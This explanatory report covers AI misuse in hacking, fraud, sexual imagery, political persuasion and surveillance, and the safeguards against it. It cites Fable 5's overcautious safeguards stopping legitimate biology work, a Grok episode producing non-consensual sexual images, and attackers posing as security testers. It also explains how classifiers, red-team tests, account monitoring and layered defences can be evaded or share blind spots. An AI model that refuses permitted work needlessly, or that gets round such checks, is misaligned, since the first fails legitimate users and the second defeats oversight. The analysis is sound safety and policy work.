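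Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element was that the victim's own AI tool helped the thieves. The other steps were poisoned developer software, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused passwords and a permission that Binance had set too broadly. "None of it required a model," Segal told the newspaper. But Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, said, "AI is just making hacking so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

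Zhao may be right about hacking in general, but Segal's reading fits the known facts of this theft better. The thieves might have used AI for other steps too, but nobody has shown that they did. If Segal is right, better refusals in public models would probably have made little difference. Binance could have done more by limiting what its internal tool could access, and by having its engineers run strangers' code on a disposable virtual machine, which Segal says would have defeated the job-interview trick.

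### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more in the long run. They compare AI with fuzzers, programs that feed random input into software to make it crash. People once feared that fuzzers would mostly help attackers, but fuzzers are now an important part of protecting open-source code. A software maker can also run a model on new code before anyone else sees it, and fix a flaw for all users at once.

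Attackers may be ahead for now. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own network could lose systems that patients depend on.

Patches create another difficulty because they show attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on 21 known Microsoft flaws, and the model produced exploits for 18 of them, the first in 31 minutes. The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that each exploit cost under $2,000, for work that takes an expert weeks. Users who wait a month to install a patch used to be partly protected by the time attackers needed to write an exploit, but they are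 losing that protection.

Suppose a company publishes patches for 10 serious flaws a week and its customers install each one after 30 days. If attackers need 21 days to build an exploit from a patch, each flaw leaves customers exposed for 9 days. The 10 flaws patched each week therefore add up to 90 "flaw-days" of exposure.

| Invented case | Flaws patched per week | Exploit ready | Patch installed | Window per flaw | Flaw-days |
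|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow attackers | 10 | Day 21 | Day 30 | 9 days | 90 |
| AI speeds up the attackers | 10 | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 days | 290 |
| AI also doubles the flaws found | 20 | Day 1 | Day 30 | 29 days | 580 |
| Customers install in half the time | 20 | Day 1 | Day 15 | 14 days | 280 |
| Customers install in two days | 20 | Day 1 | Day 2 | 1 day | 20 |

In the third row, finding more flaws increases exposure because customers install the patches too slowly. The company should still look for flaws, since attackers with a similar model could find the same ones. But fast installation reduces exposure the most, by a wide margin. When installation takes two days, exposure is lower than at the start, even with twice as many flaws and much faster attackers.

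The table covers the time after a patch is released. Before then, anyone who discovers the flaw independently can exploit it, and only releasing the patch sooner shortens that period. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic has reported still have no patch.

After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC told organisations to patch within hours and expose less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Many will struggle to patch that quickly, because a hasty patch can break a system that people rely on. Exposing less to the internet also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. If attackers could not reach half the vulnerable machines in the example, exposure in every row would fall by about half.

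So far, AI seems to be helping well-staffed software makers and making organisations that neglect basic security easier to attack. In early November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, and that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported more AI-assisted attacks, which used old weaknesses. The models that reached real systems during tests over the summer, which a later section covers, also mostly used basic means such as exposed passwords.

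### Dual use

A technology is dual-use if the same ability serves both harmful and legitimate purposes. Anthropic's Mythos Preview became skilled at attacking software through general improvements in coding and reasoning, rather than through training specifically for attacks. The same improvements also made it better at repairing flaws.

Attackers and defenders may ask a model for the same help. A program's maintainer may ask it to find a flaw and demonstrate that the flaw is real, which an attacker would also want. The maintainer has good reason to ask for a demonstration, because poor AI-generated bug reports are flooding open-source projects and a working example separates real flaws from false ones. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their networks before criminals do, and these testers need help with nearly every stage of an intrusion.

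Some requests are easier to judge, since few defenders need software that locks a stranger's files for ransom. For many others, the difference between a test and a crime is whether the system's owner has agreed to it. A model usually can't tell this from the request, which is why the attackers of 2025 could pose as testers. If a developer blocks every request an attacker might make, it also blocks defenders, and attackers can switch to an open-weight model. Since October 2026 Anthropic has instead offered vetted security professionals three levels of access with fewer blocks.

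## Fraud, sexual images, political manipulation and surveillance

Criminals already use AI against large numbers of people, mostly to take their money or to make sexual images of them. Bengio and colleagues describe such crimes as well documented, but found little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Most figures come from complaint lines and charities, which can count only the cases they learn about.

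### Fraud

Fraudsters use AI to impersonate people and to keep up more conversations than they could manage alone. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), based on complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes the main schemes. In a "distress" scam, the caller uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative who urgently needs money. Other criminals write to a company's staff in the style of its chief executive and ask them to wire a payment. Impostors also disguise their voices in online job interviews, usually to get into the employer's computer network.

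Investment scams cost victims the most. The fraudster befriends someone online, persuades them to put money into a fake trading platform and shows them invented profits. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the fraudster demands taxes and fees. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia run many of the cryptocurrency versions, using trafficking victims as forced labour. A chat model reduces the work needed because it can quickly produce thousands of conversations that all read differently. Fraudsters also use fake videos of celebrities endorsing the investments.

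In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. These made up about 2% of all complaints to the center and 4% of all losses.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | All reported losses | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
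| Technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Employment | $13 million | $363 million | 3.5% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

These figures include any complaint that contains information about AI, whether or not AI made a difference. Some victims may have lost money to an ordinary scam that merely advertised an "AI trading system". The FBI also points out that many victims never realise they were talking to a machine, so their complaints may not be counted. The breakdown by type is incomplete, because its rows add up to only about 13,500 complaints and $799 million. The FBI first used the category in 2025, so the figures cannot yet show a trend.

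Most victims of fraud never report it. To correct for this, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, estimated that all fraud in the United States, with or without AI, cost between $31.3 billion and $195.9 billion in 2024 (FTC, 2025). For the higher figure, it assumed that only 2% of losses under $1,000 and 6.7% of larger losses appear in its data. For the lower figure, it assumed that everyone who lost $10,000 or more reported it. Those large losses make up 93% of the reported money, and the study behind the reporting rates included no case with an average loss that high. Because the two estimates differ by a factor of six, nobody can give an exact figure for AI's share.

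Reported fraud losses have risen by nearly 430% since 2020, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. AI may well be adding to the more recent growth, but something else started it. In the FBI's data, losses had already risen from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT only appeared at the end of that year.

Some of the best defences work whether or not the fraudster used AI. When a victim reports a transfer quickly, the FBI can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money. In 2024 it did this in 2,651 cases, and the banks froze $469 million of the $651.5 million at stake, the FTC reports.

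### Sexual images made without consent

Image models can turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic sexual image, and "nudification" apps let users do this without any skill. People also use image models to make child sexual abuse material, some of which shows real, recognisable victims.

The most consistent counts come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds sexual abuse images of children online and has them removed. Its analysts identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14% on the year before, according to *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (IWF, 2026). The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,440, and *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’* (IWF, 2026) classed 65% of them in the most severe category under British law. In the first half of 2026 the analysts found 6,310 images, compared with 4,512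 in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that girls appeared in 98% of the images for which analysts recorded age and gender.

The latest count covers only still images, so it leaves out videos, which increased rapidly in 2025. If the total rose 14% that year while videos went from almost none to 3,440, still images must have fallen from roughly 7,000 to about 4,500. The 2026 figure is therefore partly a recovery from a low year, although 6,310 in six months is still a faster rate than in 2024. Such counts also depend on where analysts look and how much time they have.

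AI material appears in a small share of confirmed reports of child abuse imagery. The IWF handled 312,030 such reports in 2025 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026). Only 491 reports contained realistic AI material, up from 193 (IWF, *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%*, 2026). That is about one in 600, but one report can cover many images, so the ratio is a poor guide to the share of images made with AI.

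British children can use a service called Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves taken down. In the first half of 2026, they made 420 reports about images they believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that not all of these fakes involved AI.

For adults, the largest known episode came from a mainstream product, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can call on Grok in public replies. From late December 2025, many of them asked it to undress people in photographs, mostly women, and it produced the images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a sample of 20,000 Grok images and estimated that the chatbot had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The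 Center counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised, so its estimate isn't comparable with the IWF's count of criminal material.

Regulators reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, began investigating X on 12 January 2026, California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January. By then X had limited image generation to paying users and announced that it would stop Grok from putting real people into revealing clothes.

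The fourth of the five conditions for safety failed here. The danger was familiar and other developers already refused such requests, but xAI had not applied the safeguard. Grok ran on the company's own servers, so public pressure could at least get the product changed. Regulators can't get a model changed this way when someone runs an altered open-weight version at home. Britain already bans AI-generated child abuse images and the adaptation of models to make them, with up to five years in prison for developing such a model, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026). Milmo's *Rapid rise in AI-generated child abuse content, warns watchdog* (2026) reports that campaigners still think regulation is struggling to keep up. Part of the trouble is that the police must find offenders before they can enforce a ban.

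### Political manipulation

A campaign, a company or a foreign government could use chatbots to change people's political views. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest test of this. Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. Each model had instructions to argue for a set position, and a control group had no such conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after.

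People who talked to a model that was trying to persuade them ended up, on average, 9.4 points closer to its position than the control group. This doesn't mean that 9.4% of them changed sides, since someone who moves from 30 to 39 still disagrees. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system built for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points. In one of the three experiments, they contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained.

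The experiments also tested what makes a model persuasive, and the results go against some common fears. Giving a model personal information about the participant added less than one point to its persuasive effect. Training with ten times the computing power added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were 3.5 points apart. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

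The most effective instruction told the model to use many facts and pieces of evidence, but it also reduced accuracy. Under the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, against fewer than 6 on average, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. The inaccurate claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it became less accurate without becoming significantly more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model gets more claims wrong when it produces many of them quickly, which is bad for public debate even if nobody intends to lie.

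Groups with fewer resources than the richest developers can also use these methods. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose the replies of a small open-weight model. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. A political group with a modest budget could do the same, and because the model's weights are open, no developer could stop it by closing its account.

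Opinions on policies are also easier to move than choices between candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes a companion study in *Nature* with more than 2,000 participants, in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her after about six minutes.

Campaigns used AI widely in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Nieman Lab, citing the journalism institute Poynter, reported that they spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements. By 11 October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% of them did not disclose it, according to Fortune. Some videos used AI only to replace stock footage, while others showed opponents saying things they had never said.

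The first number is an amount of money and the second is a count of missing labels, so neither measures changed votes. An advertisement changes a vote only if someone watches it, believes it, still remembers it on election day and would otherwise have voted differently or stayed at home. The laboratory results don't show how often this happens, because the researchers paid participants and tested conversations, while an advertisement is closer to the weaker, one-way message. Hackenburg and colleagues see attention as the main obstacle outside the laboratory.

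Suppose a campaign reaches a million voters and 2% of them agree to a long conversation with its chatbot. If one in fifty of those 20,000 people switches to the campaign's candidate, the campaign gains 400 votes, which could decide a very close race but few others. An opponent's chatbot might offset even that gain. A fabricated speech still wrongs the candidate and deceives viewers, even if it doesn't change the result.

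### When the user is a government

Mass surveillance used to need many people. In an imaginary country of 10 million inhabitants who each send 20 messages a day, the state would need 50,000 officers to read everything if each officer could read 4,000 messages a day. If a model reads a thousand messages for ten cents, the same work costs $20,000 a day. The model will make mistakes, and if it wrongly flags one message in a thousand, it will produce 200,000 false suspicions a day. That would be unworkable for a government that respects its courts, but it might not deter one that wants to frighten people.

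The same saving of labour could concentrate power. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse orders or tell the press. AI systems that do this work would remove part of that check. Data can't yet confirm or rule out this possibility, because governments keep most of their surveillance secret and people have no equivalent of a complaint line for reporting it.

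When the user is an elected government acting within the law, it is hard to say who decides which uses of AI are harmful. This was the central question in Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense in early 2026. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million, and its models were already in use on classified networks. The department wanted the right to use them for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

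The Pentagon said that it had no plans for either use and that existing law already restricted both. It objected to a private supplier having a veto. Officials, unlike a company's chief executive, answer to an elected president and to Congress, and a commander can't stop mid-operation to ask whether a contract permits the next step.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the law had not kept up with the technology. American agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing from commercial brokers without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. Amodei also argued that current models were not reliable enough to operate weapons without human oversight. He did not object to foreign intelligence work or to partly autonomous weapons.

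Neither side gave way by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that might endanger national security. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked the government's measures that month, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend the designation.

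Anthropic seems to me to have the better case on weapons, because a maker is well placed to judge whether its product is reliable enough for a task. On surveillance, the Pentagon is right that a company is a poor substitute for a legislature. But requiring uses to be "lawful" protects people very little where no law covers the practice, and Congress had not passed one. A company's refusal is also a weak stopgap. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline, saying that the agreement included similar limits.

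People who say regulation can make AI safe assume that the government will do the restraining. When the government is the user, as in this dispute, courts, legislators, voters or suppliers have to restrain it.

### Learning from frequent harms

Fraud and abusive images harm many people separately, whereas a biological attack could harm a great many at once. Each case is small in scale but can still be serious for the victim. The average loss in the FBI's AI-related complaints was about $40,000, and a child shown in a fake abusive image can't be sure that every copy has been deleted.

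Frequent harms are easier to learn from. If complaints arrived at random at a rate of 22,364 a year, chance alone would typically move the yearly total by only about 150, so a 10% fall after a new safeguard would be easy to notice. In practice, changes in what people report would make the effect harder to measure, but better surveys could correct for some of that. Banks and police can try a safeguard, see whether losses fall and try again.

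It is hard to judge from experience whether a safeguard against rare disasters works. Suppose a certain type of attack happens once in 50 years on average, and a safeguard halves the rate. The probability of 50 years without an attack is then 61% with the safeguard and 37% without it, so 50 years without one would be weak evidence that the safeguard worked. Cyberattacks are an intermediate case, because defenders can learn something from the many ordinary ones about the rare ones that could shut down a hospital system or a power grid.

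Learning by experience means that some people are harmed before the lesson is learned. With Grok, that harm was avoidable, because xAI could have learned from other developers' refusals. Learning also requires someone able and willing to act on the evidence. Mass surveillance is dangerous even when it grows slowly, because it can weaken the journalists, courts and opposition parties who would otherwise expose and stop it.

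## Technical safeguards against misuse

Most of the misuse described so far starts with a request to a model. Developers put several safeguards between the request and a usable answer. They call these safeguards layers because each should stop some of what the others miss.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help in making a dangerous virus. The model may be unable to help because its developer removed the relevant texts from the training data. If it is able to help, it may refuse. A separate classifier may block the request or cut off the answer. The developer may notice a pattern in the user's requests and close the account, or offer such help only to people it has vetted. If the user asks for a fake photograph instead, a hidden watermark in the image may later show that a machine made it.

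### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Developers can search the training texts for dangerous material and delete it before pretraining. The search has to use little computation per document, because there are hundreds of millions of documents. It also has to be fairly precise, because deleting all the biology along with the dangerous material would leave a model of little use to doctors.

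In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a way to filter dangerous biology out of a model's training data. They scanned every document for terms common in papers on the subject. More than 90% of the documents passed this check and needed no further review. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, could then decide which of the rest to delete. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and deleted everything the scan had flagged, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

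The team then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without filtering, and tested them on biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They first had to clean up the test, because a model could score 46% on the four-option questions just by picking the longest answer. When the filtered models had to judge each answer without seeing the other options, they did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

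Anyone who has a model's weights can also try to teach it what the developer left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The models resisted well throughout, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One alternative they tested, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Its effect wore off even when they retrained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

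A filtered model can still use dangerous text that a user supplies or that it finds with a search tool. The user could have read the same text without the model, which limits the uplift. Circuit breaking reduced this weakness, so the two methods work better together, but no combination resisted every attack. The models were also far smaller than frontier models, and the test measured knowledge of facts. A much stronger model might work out some of the missing material from the biology left in its training data.

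Hacking skills have proved harder to filter out. Moonshot AI removed security-related material from two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training before it released the weights. It also tested a version trained with that material included, using an in-house benchmark that required the model to exploit real software flaws. Constantin (2026) gives the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

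| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The new training had raised the score by 57 points, and the cuts lowered it by 9.5, about a sixth of the gain. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the model learned to hack from security content in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning, although nobody had set out to teach it, and that the ability grew as Moonshot scaled up post-training. An exploit is a program, so a model that programs well keeps much of the skill even after the developer removes the training material on hacking. Moonshot also started later than O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered from the beginning. Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained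 version of K3, whose pretraining was already complete.

Moonshot's cuts probably changed little about what attackers could do, because anyone who wanted a free model for hacking could already get DeepSeek's, which did better on Moonshot's own test. The cuts would have mattered more if DeepSeek had made them too.

### Training the model to refuse

During post-training, developers show the model harmful requests with suitable refusals, and reward it for refusing similar requests. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, because the same model both answers and refuses.

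Refusal training is limited because it mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge, without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier researchers who called such changes a "wrapper" around abilities that a little more training can restore. The model also usually can't check who is asking, as the spies showed when they posed as security testers.

Results depend heavily on the developer's effort. In July 2026, British and American government testers at UK AISI / CAISI (2026) asked Kimi K3 to write exploits and attack a simulated company network, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting either. When developers train more aggressively for refusal, the model starts to refuse harmless requests too. It may do so more often for some groups of people than for others, as a later section discusses.

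### Classifiers on requests and answers

Refusal relies on the same model that the user is trying to persuade, so many developers add a separate classifier. It can check the request, the answer or both, and can stop an answer halfway through.

Anthropic trains its classifiers using a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. A language model uses the list to generate example conversations, and the classifiers learn from them. To change the policy, Anthropic can rewrite the list and retrain the classifiers. The first public version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

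*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) greatly reduced the computation the system needs by dividing the work. A probe, which is a very small calculation on numbers the chatbot already produces as it writes, checks every conversation and adds almost no computation. In a month of real traffic, it passed about 5.5% of conversations to a larger classifier. The classifier evaluates the answer together with the request, since an answer may look harmless without the question. The system blocks the conversation if the combined score is too high.

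To test the safeguard, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic counted a method as a high-risk flaw if it worked on more than five of the questions.

| | Earlier design | Newest design |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk flaws found | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 1 in 198,000 attempts |
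| Flaws per 100,000 attempts | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Real traffic refused | 0.073% | 0.050% |
| Relative computing cost | 100 | 3.5 |

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions against the newest design. On a fixed collection of about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe alone let about 1.4% succeed, and adding a classifier lowered that rate further.

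The saving in computing is clear, but the drop in flaws is less certain than it appears in the table. At the earlier rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 flaws in 198,000 attempts. If each attempt were independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. An intermediate design also refused only 0.036% of traffic, less than the newest one, so the extra protection may have led to slightly more refusals.

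A refusal rate of 0.05% means that one request in 2,000 fails. Because refusals don't fall evenly, some users could notice even a rate this low. If biologists sent 1% of all requests and received all the refusals, 5% of their requests would fail. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

Anthropic's Fable 5 shows how very cautious safeguards can obstruct legitimate use. At launch, the system passed almost all biology questions to Opus 5, an older and weaker model, Constantin reports. Some users' sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to separate ordinary questions from dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists interpreting lab results and understanding symptoms among the requests that should now get through.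 No rewriting will settle every case, because biology is dual-use. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to develop a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from toxins in snake venom.

Fable 5 had a safeguard that limited its help with building frontier language models, and Anthropic at first hid it from users. Fortune (2026) reports that the company made the safeguard visible after criticism and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". The company warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined its classifiers. A hidden safeguard is harder for attackers to study, but honest users cannot tell a restricted answer from a poor one, so they may not know there is a restriction to complain about.

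Determined users still sometimes get past safeguards, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfect. Developers can respond quickly once they learn of a particular method. After a report of one such method led the US government to impose export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic brought the models back in July 2026 with a classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). Because that figure covers a method Anthropic already knew about, it is a poor guide to how well the classifier will block new ones.

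### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its classifier detects 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. It catches 95 malicious requests but also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its alerts are real.

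Better detection would barely change this, since there are only five more malicious requests to catch. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 1,000 to about one in 100,000.

How much these false alarms matter depends on what happens after an alert. If the system only declines to answer, it annoys 10,000 people a day, most of whom can ask again. Closing 10,000 accounts a day, or reporting their owners to the police, would be indefensible. Staff could check every alert, but this would be expensive. At five minutes per alert, the company would need about 105 people working eight hours a day.

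### Monitoring and account bans

Companies can use the same alerts more effectively by looking at accounts rather than single requests. Suppose the 100 malicious requests in the example come from 20 people who send five each, while the harmless ones come from about 200,000 customers who send 50 each. The company could then review only accounts that trigger several alerts.

| Alerts needed for a review | Malicious accounts reviewed | Innocent accounts reviewed | Share that are malicious |
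|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | about 9,760 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20 | about 240 | 8% |
| 3 | 20 | about 4 | over 80% |

If the rule requires three alerts, the company still finds practically all the attackers, and a handful of staff could do the reviews. However, the calculation assumes that false alarms are spread randomly among customers. A virologist's harmless questions may set off the classifier every day, making the virologist look very much like an attacker. An attacker who sends only one or two requests from each account will also escape the three-alert rule.

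When a company monitors use of its model, it sees a pattern of misuse only after the model has already given some answers, as happened with the espionage group of 2025. A banned user may also get around the ban by opening a new account or going to one of the illegal resellers that Britain's NCSC has described. Honest customers lose some privacy, because the company has to keep their conversations for a while and let software, and sometimes staff, read them. This is a serious objection for a law firm or a hospital.

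### Vetted access

Vetting deals with the virologist's problem directly. An organisation shows who it is and what work it does, and the developer then relaxes the safeguards for the organisation's staff, as Anthropic does for biomedical researchers and security professionals.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest a variant for companies that keep their weights private. The developer would filter dangerous knowledge out of the model and keep it in a separate database that the model could consult only when working for a trusted user. A filtered model can still use text that someone gives it, which is a weakness in an open-weight model but would be useful here.

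Vetting takes time, and it favours people with a well-known employer. A student, a volunteer open-source maintainer, or a laboratory in a country where the developer has no contacts may be just as honest but find it harder to prove. Vetting also fails when a trusted person has bad intentions or has their password stolen. Developers can't easily know how often this happens, because they learn of it only when they catch someone. A company that reports no abuse by vetted users may therefore have excellent vetting or poor monitoring.

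### Marks on AI-made content

Some misuse works by passing off AI-generated content as real. Developers can add a visible label, attach a signed record of the file's origin, or embed a watermark, which is a faint pattern that only software can detect.

One way to watermark text is to have the model secretly divide the possible next words into two halves at each step and slightly favour one half. Ordinary text uses favoured words about 50% of the time. Suppose watermarked text uses them 60% of the time. A watermarked passage of 1,000 words would then contain about 600 favoured words, while ordinary text would contain about 500, give or take 16, so a detector can be practically certain. With only 100 words, the detector has to tell 60 from 50, give or take 5. About 3% of human-written passages of that length would reach 60 by chance, so a platform that checks millions of messages would wrongly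 flag tens of thousands of them. Such watermarks therefore suit essays better than the short messages that many fraudsters send. Images and videos contain much more data to hide a pattern in.

Marks that identify AI-generated content are easy to add, but they help only if people use them and leave them in place. Heavy editing can weaken a watermark, and copying a file from one service to another often removes the record of its origin. Voluntary labeling has worked poorly in politics, where many AI videos in the 2026 midterms were not disclosed as AI. A missing mark doesn't prove that a picture is real, since many tools never add one.

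Marking a sexual image as AI-generated does not prevent it from humiliating the person it depicts, because the image is humiliating even when everyone knows it is fake. The safeguards that matter here are the ones that stop the model from making such images.

### How much the layers add up to

Other safeguards can make up for one that misses some cases, as developers often argue, but only if they don't miss the same cases.

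Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of harmful requests get past all three. Now suppose 5% of harmful requests are of a kind that no layer detects. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so testing it alone gives the same result as before. But that 5% always gets through, along with a tiny share of the rest, so the total is at least 50 times higher.

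In this example, a fourth layer with the same blind spot would barely reduce the number of harmful requests that get through. A layer that caught half of the blind-spot requests and nothing else would cut that number nearly in half. Because real attackers look for the blind spot, far more than 5% of their requests fall into it.

Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that layers can fail differently. Their probe and their larger classifier learned from similar examples, but the probe reads the chatbot's internal numbers while the classifier reads the text. The two agreed less than two text classifiers did, and together they stopped more attacks than a pair of text classifiers that used more computing power. The evidence covers only two parts of one company's defences. A developer that trains its refusals, classifiers and monitoring on examples from the same source has good reason to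 worry that they share a blind spot, and it can find out whether they do only by testing the layers together.

### Open-weight models

Once a model's weights are public, most of these layers become optional for the user.

| Layer | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Still works, but users can supply the missing text |
| Refusal training | Users can train it out |
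| Classifiers | Work only where a hosting company runs them |
| Monitoring and bans | Work only where a hosting company runs them |
| Vetted access | Gone |
| Marks on content | Users can often switch them off |

How much this matters also depends on how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability to when the open model's weights came out. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Amazon's Ergo was 175. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, but 93 days behind by 3 December, because the delay grows until someone releases a better open model. Developers may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

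A general index can understate the gap in a dangerous skill. When UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-writing tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the best models did so in 20. But Kimi K3's successor caught up with Mythos 5 on three of AISI's ranges about three months later, so it is hard to predict how large the gap will be.

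There is a strong case for accepting the risk of open weights. O'Brien and colleagues could study retraining so thoroughly because they had full access to the weights, and they published their models and data so that others could check the work. Outsiders can't study a closed model this way. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports Moonshot's argument that open weights let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. This would help the volunteers whom Anthropic's programme for defenders reached too late. Open weights also keep a few companies and governments from deciding who may use the technology. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the export controls, its customers lost access to them until July. A hospital or a small country has reason to want an open model, because nobody can take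 it back once they have downloaded it.

Moonshot tries to keep these benefits by timing its releases. It aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and Maier notes its claim that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The rule makes some sense for software, because defenders who have had a stronger model for three months have had a chance to find and repair the flaws that the open model can exploit. But open-source repairs are slow, so many flaws will remain.

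The same rule would give little protection against biological weapons, because having a better model on sale for three months does not protect people from a virus. An open model is dangerous if it can help someone make such a weapon at all, however far it is behind the frontier. Filtering the training data is the main safeguard that would still work after release, and its better results have been in biology. The section on laws discusses whether governments may restrict the publication of weights.

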